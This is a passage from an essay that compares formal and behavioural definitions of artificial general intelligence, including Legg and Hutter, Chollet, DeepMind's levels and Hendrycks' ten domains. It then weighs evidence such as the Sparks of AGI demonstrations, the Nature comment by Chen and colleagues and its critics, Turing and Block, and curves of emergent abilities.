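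They answer "sometimes yes, sometimes no" to the objection that performance matters more than process. A zombie may be good enough for many purposes, but test scores are a poor guide to how it will handle rare events, deliberate attacks and unfamiliar conditions, which matter in medicine and policing. The objection is strongest in cases like Lean, because once Lean has checked a model's proof, the proof is correct however the model found it.

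### Reasoning as success at certain tasks

A 2023 survey by Jie Huang and Kevin Chang describes reasoning as "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion. This seems to define reasoning by its process, but Lawrence and Maasch object that it does not specify which logic or what counts as systematic, so nobody could use it to show that a system is not reasoning.

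They observe that researchers often rely on a behavioural definition without stating it. Under this definition, a system reasons if it does well on tasks that an average person who had not seen them before would have to reason to solve. This is easier to test, because low scores refute the claim that a system reasons and nobody has to look inside it.

The main weakness of defining reasoning by behaviour is that a machine may not need reasoning where a person does. For example, a program that has stored the map of a maze can find the way out without the thinking a visitor would need. Defenders of the definition can insist that the tasks be new to the machine as well, which rules out stored answers but not every shortcut. Kempt and Lavie would define only some kinds of reasoning by behaviour. They expect that a system without understanding will manage other kinds only with great effort or not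 at all. To test that, someone would have to specify those kinds before seeing where models fail.

### Success in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence. They had collected about 70 existing definitions and condensed them into one idea, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard quote in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025): an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the mathematical version, an agent π has the score

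Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with the sum running over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so success in simple environments counts most.

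Suppose there were only three environments, of one, two and three bits, with weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A more versatile agent that earns 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 also scores 0.5 (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1). The full sum contains many simple environments, so a specialist in one of them would score lower, but the example shows how much the score depends on the weights.

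Nobody can calculate the exact score, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that generates each environment. Establishing K means showing that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will stop. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant c, and so changes each weight by a factor of at most 2^c, which can be enough to reverse a ranking.

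Defenders treat the formula as an ideal that practical tests can approximate. The AGI Society lists one such test, by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, that automatically generates interactive environments and can test agents of different abilities and speeds. If an agent did badly in a large sample of simple environments, there would be little reason to consider it highly intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, even though nobody could compute its exact score.

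### Efficiency of learning

Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, proposed a different definition in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Without its weighting terms, the formula looks roughly like this:

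intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test situations differ from those the system practised on. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same game, and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 990, the denominators (prior knowledge plus experience) are 20 and 1,000, and the first learner comes out 50 times as intelligent on this task.

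A claim that a model learns as efficiently as a person would be false if, on tasks new to both and with the same prior knowledge, the model needed far more experience to reach the same skill. Matching prior knowledge is difficult. A language model may learn a game from three examples after reading trillions of words. Chollet's formula counts as prior knowledge only the part of that reading that helps with the game, and nobody knows how to measure that knowledge in a network or in a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet's formal terms also depend on shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, they cannot be computed.

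Chollet's answer was to control prior knowledge instead of measuring it. The ARC-AGI puzzles use only basic ideas that nearly everyone learns early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and each puzzle should be new to whoever takes the test. The puzzles test one part of the definition. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even saturating its latest version would not prove AGI.

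### A grid of breadth and performance

The Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier definitions and concluded that AGI should be a matter of what a system can do, however it does it. Legg is one of the authors. They arranged systems in a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance:

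| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared only with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is judged against that of literate, fluent speakers. A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be given that level in the general column. In September 2023 the best language models were competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

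The grid helps explain some disagreements. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, they meant what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

A claim that a model is an Expert AGI would fail if the model fell below the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but nobody has agreed on the list of tasks. If every programming language counts as a separate task, for example, a model good at programming gains dozens of successes at once. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard benchmark, and they present the grid as a framework for building one. A later DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg (2026), takes a step toward such a benchmark. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and sets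 out a protocol for evaluating systems against human abilities.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between people's scores on many tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the paper reports scores for two models.

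| Domain | Example of a tested ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | knowing basic science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | inferring an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
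| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two scores. Both are for models that are now well out of date, so 57 per cent is not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

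Only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI, so any lower score refutes the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree is not enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, even though the definition is based on matching a well-educated adult.

The total can also mislead. A model with full marks in nine domains and none for long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent but would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores because strength in one domain cannot replace a missing ability in another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored zero for memory storage. The paper proposes a less drastic measure that averages over several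 kinds of mean, which punish imbalance to different degrees, and gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. They say that they supply the total only for convenience and that people should report the whole profile.

Their definition also raises the question of what counts as having an ability. Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting large amounts of material into its prompt, and they make up for unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. But if AGI depends on what a system can do, as Morris and colleagues hold, a workaround that gets the task done should count. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workarounds to fail on tasks that take weeks of accumulated experience, so a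 model that handled such tasks with ordinary notes and searches would undermine their objection.

Finally, people have to do much of the grading, and two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they want to specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which a developer could train a model to answer.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system outperforms nine in ten professionals at most kinds of desk work, from tax law to radiology. It learned each field from millions of worked examples, far more than any trainee sees, and would need millions more to learn another. Between rounds of training, it retains nothing from its work.

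| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI, if the system works autonomously | It outperforms people at most valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI, or not general | Whether learning new skills this slowly is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI; 90 per cent at most | It retains nothing from experience |
| Legg and Hutter | Could be low | How it does in simple, unfamiliar environments |
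| Chollet | Low intelligence | It needs vast experience for each skill |

The verdict under *Levels of AGI* is uncertain because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a key prerequisite for generality, but their grid puts no limit on how much data the learning may take. Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalise the system for its training, because that took place before the test. The system's expertise adds little to its score either, because simulating tax law would take a very long program, and the formula gives such programs almost no weight. The score depends mainly on whether the system can work out simple games it has never met.

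More testing would not settle this disagreement or the one between Agüera y Arcas and Bach. The definitions are useful for different practical questions. An employer deciding whether to buy the system mostly needs to know how well it does the job. Someone forecasting how it would handle a new disease or a new kind of crime needs to know how it learns. Real models are less extreme than this system, since they can learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

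### Whether the concept needs a sharp border

Perhaps nobody should expect agreement on a definition. Biologists study viruses without settling whether they are alive, and doctors treat patients without a formula for health. Life and health are still useful concepts because they have plenty of clear cases, and general intelligence might be useful in the same way. A premature definition could also direct research at the wrong thing. Lawrence and Maasch note that the philosopher John Broome spent five years correcting himself before he arrived at an account of reasoning, and they do not ask the field to adopt a single definition.

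A definition can also be precise but bad. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues consider this test too narrow and worry that it might encourage developers to build systems that pursue only profit.

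The comparison with health only partly justifies leaving "general intelligence" vague. Doctors can leave "health" vague because they measure blood pressure and blood sugar, and base treatment on those. A vague term also can't settle borderline cases. Whether a virus is alive depends on the definition of life, and whether a particular model is an AGI may likewise depend on the definition of general intelligence. Someone who defends leaving the term vague therefore has little basis for claiming that a model has it.

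Researchers can decide in advance what evidence would count without defining general intelligence precisely. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society. A model can clearly fall short of that threshold. Marcus had earlier proposed five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues cautioned that while failing some of those five may show that a system is not an AGI, it is unclear that passing them all would show that it is.

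### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues would drop intelligence from the evaluation of models altogether. They separate three assumptions that people often make together: that a good system does well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and that intelligence is a real property that explains the results. They keep only the assumption about breadth and define a model's generality as its average performance:

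E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. Legg and Hutter's score and the total that Hendrycks and colleagues use are also weighted combinations of results. Legg and Hutter fix the weights by simplicity, and Hendrycks and colleagues fix them equally across ten domains, whereas Dhar and colleagues let the evaluator choose a diverse and representative sample of tasks.

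The choice of Q can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model scores 0.9 in translation, 0.8 in coding and 0.2 in reading charts, while another scores 0.7 in all three. If the tasks come up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, the first model averages 0.73 and the second 0.70. If translation and charts swap frequencies, the first model's average falls to 0.52 and the second's stays at 0.70. A claim that one model is more general than another is therefore testable only after someone has stated Q, and it may be false under a different Q. Dhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because evaluators can add new tasks as people find new uses for models.

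To show that breadth does not presuppose intelligence, they imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The third optimises average performance across all three and succeeds. They stipulate these outcomes, so the example shows that someone can pursue breadth without the other assumptions, but it is not evidence that real abilities lack a common source. Their better argument is that performance on different tasks can be correlated because the tasks overlap in what they demand. If so, intelligence is not needed to explain the correlations.

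An average score may not show where a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues also plot success against difficulty. They calculate the spread S of the curve and use 1/S as a measure of generality. A model that solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it should get a higher generality score than one whose successes are scattered.

The formula does this when the two models have the same total success, but it gives odd results when they do not. For a model that solves every task up to difficulty a and none above it, S² is a³/12. Generality is then about 3.5 when a = 1 and about 0.43 when a = 4. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, yet it scores one-eighth as general. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how much a model can do.

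Dropping the concept of intelligence also makes it harder to predict performance on new kinds of task. Dhar and colleagues show that testing on n independent tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating a model's average by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would give an estimate about ten times as precise. But this applies only to tasks drawn from the same Q. To expect a model to succeed at a kind of task outside Q, we need some reason to think its abilities are connected, and a shared underlying capacity is one of the reasons people have offered.

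## Demonstrations and the inference from behaviour to intelligence

People who credit language models with a shared underlying capacity usually infer it from what the models do. The best-known early attempt is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's 2023 paper on GPT-4. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its successes and failures are of historical interest. But many people still argue from striking examples in the same way.

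### How the Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4

The researchers had six months with an unrestricted version of GPT-4 before OpenAI fine-tuned it for release, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). They had signed non-disclosure agreements, so a small group met every Friday to compare what they had seen, David Kestenbaum reported in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*.

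The lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, who has since moved to OpenAI, explained in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) why the group distrusted ordinary benchmarks. Nobody in the group knew what text OpenAI had used for training, and GPT-4 could reproduce a code that Google had hidden in its BIG-bench tests to reveal whether a model had seen them. Tests designed for people also leave out abilities that every human candidate has. GPT-4 outscored all the human users of a website that offered mock Amazon job interviews, but the interviews did not test whether a candidate would remember today's work tomorrow. The group therefore made up tasks that it believed were nowhere on the internet.

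In one demonstration, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The answer from ChatGPT, the older model, was to balance the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4's was to lay the book flat, arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and add the laptop, the bottle and then the nail, point upwards on the bottle cap. Bubeck was confident that this answer was not online. If he was right, GPT-4 did not copy it whole, though it may have combined familiar pieces of advice, such as using a wide, flat object as the base.

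Bubeck also asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. It wrote a program that drew an oval body, rectangular legs, a mane and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a unicorn, so the researchers deleted the horn from the program, turned the animal to face the other way and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered code. It put the horn on the head. This is better evidence than the first drawing, because a model that had only memorised the picture would probably have put the horn back in its old position.

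Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a puzzle about what people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. When they come back, where does each of them think the cat is? GPT-4 answered correctly for both men and added that the cat thinks it is in the box and that the box and the basket think nothing. Psychologists have used such puzzles for decades, so this one did not meet the group's own standard of novelty, and GPT-4 may have relied on similar examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later models also pass such tests but can still fail when the tests are changed slightly.

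The researchers also reported failures. Bubeck described giving GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asking which digit to change to get a different total. For a total of 591, one can try the digits in turn and find that changing the 7 in 3 × 7 to an 8 works. GPT-4 would pick a digit more or less at random, then produce a justification for the wrong answer because the mistake was now part of the text it was continuing.

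Bubeck also conceded that intelligence is very hard to define, but said that "we recognize it when we see it". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who considered the paper a sales pitch in the format of research, pointed out to the New York Times that its introduction called the approach subjective and informal and conceded that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. The New York Times report appeared in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

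"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" claimed that GPT-4 could be seen as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system. Gary Marcus asked, in a post that Communications of the ACM republished, whether a calculator would also qualify. Any failure could be attributed to GPT-4 being incomplete, so it is hard to say what result would have refuted the claim.

Outsiders could not check the results either, because they had no access to the version the researchers had tested. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Someone who repeated a task and got a worse answer therefore could not tell whether the researchers had been lucky or the released model was weaker.

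### What a collection of examples leaves out

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician at Microsoft, told Kestenbaum a story about how much one good answer can mislead. In Tel Aviv, Eldan and his wife, a psychologist, ran into a mathematics professor who began describing his research. She said he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from her husband. She happened to be right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan says she can keep this up for a couple of minutes on any topic.

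Readers cannot judge how much a paper's striking answers show about a model unless they know how many other answers there were. Suppose one model succeeds on 10 per cent of unfamiliar tasks and another on 90 per cent. Researchers who try 200 tasks on each can expect about 20 good answers even from the weaker model, so they could print 20 from either. The likelihood ratio of the printed examples is then close to 1. If the researchers instead draw 20 tasks at random from a list they fixed in advance, and report every result, the probability of exactly 18 successes is about 0.29 for the stronger model and less than one in a quadrillion for the weaker one.

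Nothing suggests that the Microsoft group selected its examples this severely, and it had scores for some tasks, such as the mock interviews. But for the egg, unicorn and cat examples, readers have no count of failures and don't know how the researchers chose what to try and what to print.

The group also ran the stacking problem on ChatGPT, a useful comparison that showed GPT-4 was better than its predecessor. A more informative study would give the same set of tasks to other systems and to people, and use judges who did not know where each answer came from. Bubeck knew he had asked for a unicorn when he looked at the ovals and rectangles, so his enthusiasm is no substitute for a blind test. Such a test would mix the drawing with others and ask people who had not seen the request to name the animal. The drawing might well have passed.

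One genuine success refutes the claim that no language model can do a certain thing, however many failures came before it. Kamar had at first thought that a system with "text in text out" could not create images, and the unicorn showed that it could. In 2023 Bubeck named a much harder test of the same kind, proving a theorem that people did not know how to prove. He said that GPT-4 could not do it and that success would leave no ambiguity. Later models have done it, as the unit distance proof shows. But showing that models can do something once thought impossible for them does not establish that they can do nearly everything that people can.

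### The case that Chen and colleagues make

The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues relies on the range of things that models can do instead of a few striking answers. Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. To decide how much is enough, they compare a system with clear cases, such as humans, who are generally intelligent, and pocket calculators, which are not. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They do not require a model to master every subject, because no person has done so.

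Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes in an article about their comment. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They concluded in February 2026 that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that the third is a higher standard than we apply to nearly any person.

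The step from this evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, in which one compares the available explanations of some facts and accepts the one that accounts for them best. Chen and colleagues observe that we already judge other people's understanding this way, from their conversation and the problems they solve rather than by looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they ask us to treat models in the same way.

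They then answer a series of objections. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text. If that were true, Johnson explains, models should fail on new problems. Olympiad results count against the objection because the organisers write new problems for each contest.

Another objection is that models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The researchers at Microsoft could have asked GPT-4, for example, what would happen to the stack if someone replaced the book with a ball. This makes the claim testable, but it also settles by definition a question many critics have about what is inside the network. Researchers can investigate that question directly.

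Chen and colleagues use the example of the Oracle of Delphi to answer critics who think that intelligence requires agency. They argue that an oracle that answered every question correctly but never acted on its own initiative would still be intelligent, so a model that waits for instructions can be intelligent too. Will Conner, a commenter at the philosophy blog Daily Nous, objected that general intelligence plausibly includes the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the example does not show otherwise. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post at the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, suggested that companies choose not to give models independent goals because they want predictable products, and cited research on agents that set their own goals. If so, the objection about agency may apply to today's products but not to the technology.

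The comment is less consistent about physical skills. Chen and colleagues say it is "anthropocentric" to require them, since we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence. Daniel Story replied at Daily Nous that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it refers to the tasks that humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien lacks some of what the definition requires. Chen and colleagues could exclude such tasks, but would then need a principle for deciding which human abilities count as cognitive. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) warns in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence".

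### Turing's game and Block's machine

Alan Turing proposed the lowest of the three levels in 1950. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would guess wrong at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

In 2025 researchers in San Diego ran this three-way version with modern language models. When they prompted GPT-4.5 to adopt a suitable persona, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. A judge who cannot tell the difference would pick the model half the time, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people did. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 per cent. Both rates fell sharply without the persona.

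This large drop without the persona makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of intelligence. The persona changed how the model presented itself but not what it had learned in training, so the judges were apparently responding in large part to its manner. The study does show that models can hold short conversations that people cannot distinguish from human ones. Fluent conversation was once a serious obstacle for machines, but Chen and colleagues treat it as only the first level and do not rest their case on it.

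Block's imaginary machine, which he described in 1981, raises a more basic difficulty. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and returns the next line. Its replies are as clever as the programmers could make them, but it only searches a list.

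Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is, good conversation does not guarantee intelligence, and no definition of intelligence that relies on typed answers alone can be right.

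Evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so Chen and colleagues can accept Block's point and still treat behaviour as a sign of intelligence. They can add that a language model is not a look-up table. GPT-3's parameters could store only a minute fraction of the possible conversations, so a model that handles most of them must use a more compact method. That method might still fall well short of general intelligence, since a store of common passages and thousands of narrow rules for adapting them would also be far smaller than Block's list.

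### Taking account of how models are made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin brought up the look-up table in his reply to the comment on both blogs. At Daily Nous he also cited language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

Maudlin has a better argument, which does not depend on the table. An inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including where the system came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, answers that are strong evidence of intelligence in an unaided person may be weaker evidence in a computer. Maudlin denies that this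 is a prejudice in favour of humans, since he would be much more willing to credit an evolved alien with intelligence.

Training on so much text by intelligent people makes a system more likely to show the behaviour without being intelligent, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favour of intelligence. It also weakens the analogy with an alien on the radio, because the alien has presumably not read our books and so could not explain chemistry well by imitating our chemists.

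In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same difference. Vannacci objects to treating people and models as equal black boxes. We do not fully understand how human minds work, and we have no other explanation of what people do. We know how language models operate because engineers built them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism is already a sufficient explanation, and anyone who claims general intelligence has to produce behaviour that the mechanism alone cannot explain.

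Probably no behaviour could meet this demand. A computer program's calculations account for everything it does, just as the firing of nerve cells presumably accounts for what people do. Neither explanation rules out intelligence. Developers can also know how they trained a network without knowing what procedures it learned. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci is right that people and models are not equally mysterious, but we understand models' training and basic operations much better than the learned procedures that matter here.

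Feser denies that the dispute is about the best explanation. When the magicians Penn and Teller perform a trick, nobody considers real magic as a hypothesis, because we know that their methods can produce only an illusion. Feser says the same of computers because they handle only form, not meaning, which is also the reason Gilestro finds in Floridi. More data would therefore yield only "a more convincing simulation". But with Penn and Teller, we know how each trick could work and that sleight of hand is enough. Whether a network that processes only form can come to grasp meaning is the disputed question, and calling the answer conceptual does not settle it. A reader of Feser's blog asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence, so that computers will never show it. On the argument as Feser gives it, there seems to be none, and Gilestro calls this position a trap.

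### The reply in *Nature* and what later results changed

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply to the comment in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer version on his newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking ever better statistical approximation for intelligence and of weakening older definitions, which required robust competence in unfamiliar environments.

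They mainly argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. This does not show that the pigeons had an abstract idea of a person or could reason about one. In a more recent study, which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even where the prompt flagged the uncertainty. A test that recorded only the ratings would have missed this difference.

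The study is useful because it tests cases where the two processes would lead to different results. It is also a study of behaviour, and it undermines the practice of comparing only final answers. A defender of the comment could agree that tests should also record how well a system's confidence fits the evidence.

Several of the factual premises are now out of date. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of the problems were obscure and partly because the proofs mostly recombined existing techniques. That was a fair description in February. A commenter at Leiter Reports quoted a paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems that said much the same and warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. The unit distance problem also comes from Erdős, but it was famous and experts had failed to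 solve it for decades, so obscurity cannot explain AI's success on it. Nor can obscurity explain the work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

They also wrote that models struggle with reasoning over long tasks. Models working as agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this claim needs at least a higher threshold for what counts as long. They cited analyses from 2023, already old when the reply appeared, to support their claim that the best systems could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They also cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. It is too early to check that forecast, and the result would be weak evidence either way, because firms can be slow to use a capable system.

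Later results have weakened their other remark less, that models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate tasks. Chen and colleagues accept both points and deny only that intelligence requires goals of one's own. The argument from the pigeons is about what can be inferred from success, so no mathematical result refutes it, however impressive.

### Whether intelligence is still the best explanation

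The central question is whether general intelligence is still the best explanation of what models do once we account for their training on human text. The main alternative explanation is that training has produced many narrower procedures, which draw on stored examples and together cover most of what people ask for.

This affects the two halves of the case in *Nature*, breadth and depth, differently. Breadth is excellent evidence of general intelligence in a person. Nobody lives long enough to learn a separate set of tricks for law, chemistry, poetry and programming, so someone who is good at all of them must be able to learn and reason in a general way. A model trained on trillions of words has had the opportunity to learn the tricks separately, so its breadth is weaker evidence of general intelligence. This objection applies less to depth on new problems, because there is no solution to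 copy. But depth can still be narrow, since a system might be superb at mathematics and little else.

The distinction between interpolation, which fills in gaps between training examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them, is hard to apply to language models. Some critics believe that it settles the matter because models only interpolate. On these grounds, a commenter at Leiter Reports with a long career in computational mathematics saw no reason to expect original proofs from models, though models have since produced some. Another commenter had already explained the problem with the distinction. If a network has trained on houses of 50 to 200 square metres, a house of 120 lies between its examples. But with 100 training examples and 1,000 independent variables, a new example falls within the observed range of all 1,000 variables only about twice in a billion cases, even though the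 probability for any one variable is 99/101, or about 0.98. By this standard, nearly everything that a network does with new input, including its trivial successes, is extrapolation.

The same commenter pointed out that reasoning models are also trained by reward, so they no longer learn only by predicting human text. This weakens the idea that they merely imitate what people have written. It also allows a new version of the rival explanation, that a model may be strong specifically on tasks whose answers its developers could check.

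One explanation may not have to cover everything. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a collection of related abilities, and so answers the question in the comment's title with yes in one sense and no in another. If that is right, each success supports a claim about some of these abilities, and the successes together do not show that a single ability underlies them all.

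One way to make the inference more rigorous is to ask what an explanation predicts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this for beliefs, testing whether a model's different outputs fit together well enough to be predicted by supposing that it has certain beliefs. This worked well for highly capable models but was not a productive way to describe early ones. The researchers concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models really believe anything. Even so, the description is justified because it predicts answers that nobody had yet seen. An appeal to general intelligence should likewise predict success on tasks where the rival explanation predicts failure.

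Such tasks are harder to find than one might expect. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues on his blog that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Models learn from the opinions, so they decide cases by the stated rules, as law students do, and miss the unstated reasons. This limit comes from training on text, but law students, who are generally intelligent, make the same mistake because they lack the same information. A commenter attributed the mistake to ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A more informative test would give a model and a capable newcomer the same facts about an unfamiliar problem, with enough information to work out the answer but no similar case to copy.

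## Performance curves and the meaning of emergence

A demonstration shows what one model can do, whereas the claim about scale concerns a series of models. The usual evidence for that claim is a graph that plots each model's score on some test against its size. People disagree about what such graphs show, and about whether "emergence" describes the graph or the network.

### The addition curve

Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and added that people could not have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, scores stay close to the level of random guessing up to some size and then rise well above that level.

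Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues take from Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Someone who had seen only the results for the two smaller models would hardly have expected 80 per cent.

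Researchers also had practical reasons to take such curves seriously. With one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's later model PaLM, which had broadly the same design and 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. Wei and colleagues use this case to show that failure at one size can be a poor guide to how a larger model will perform.

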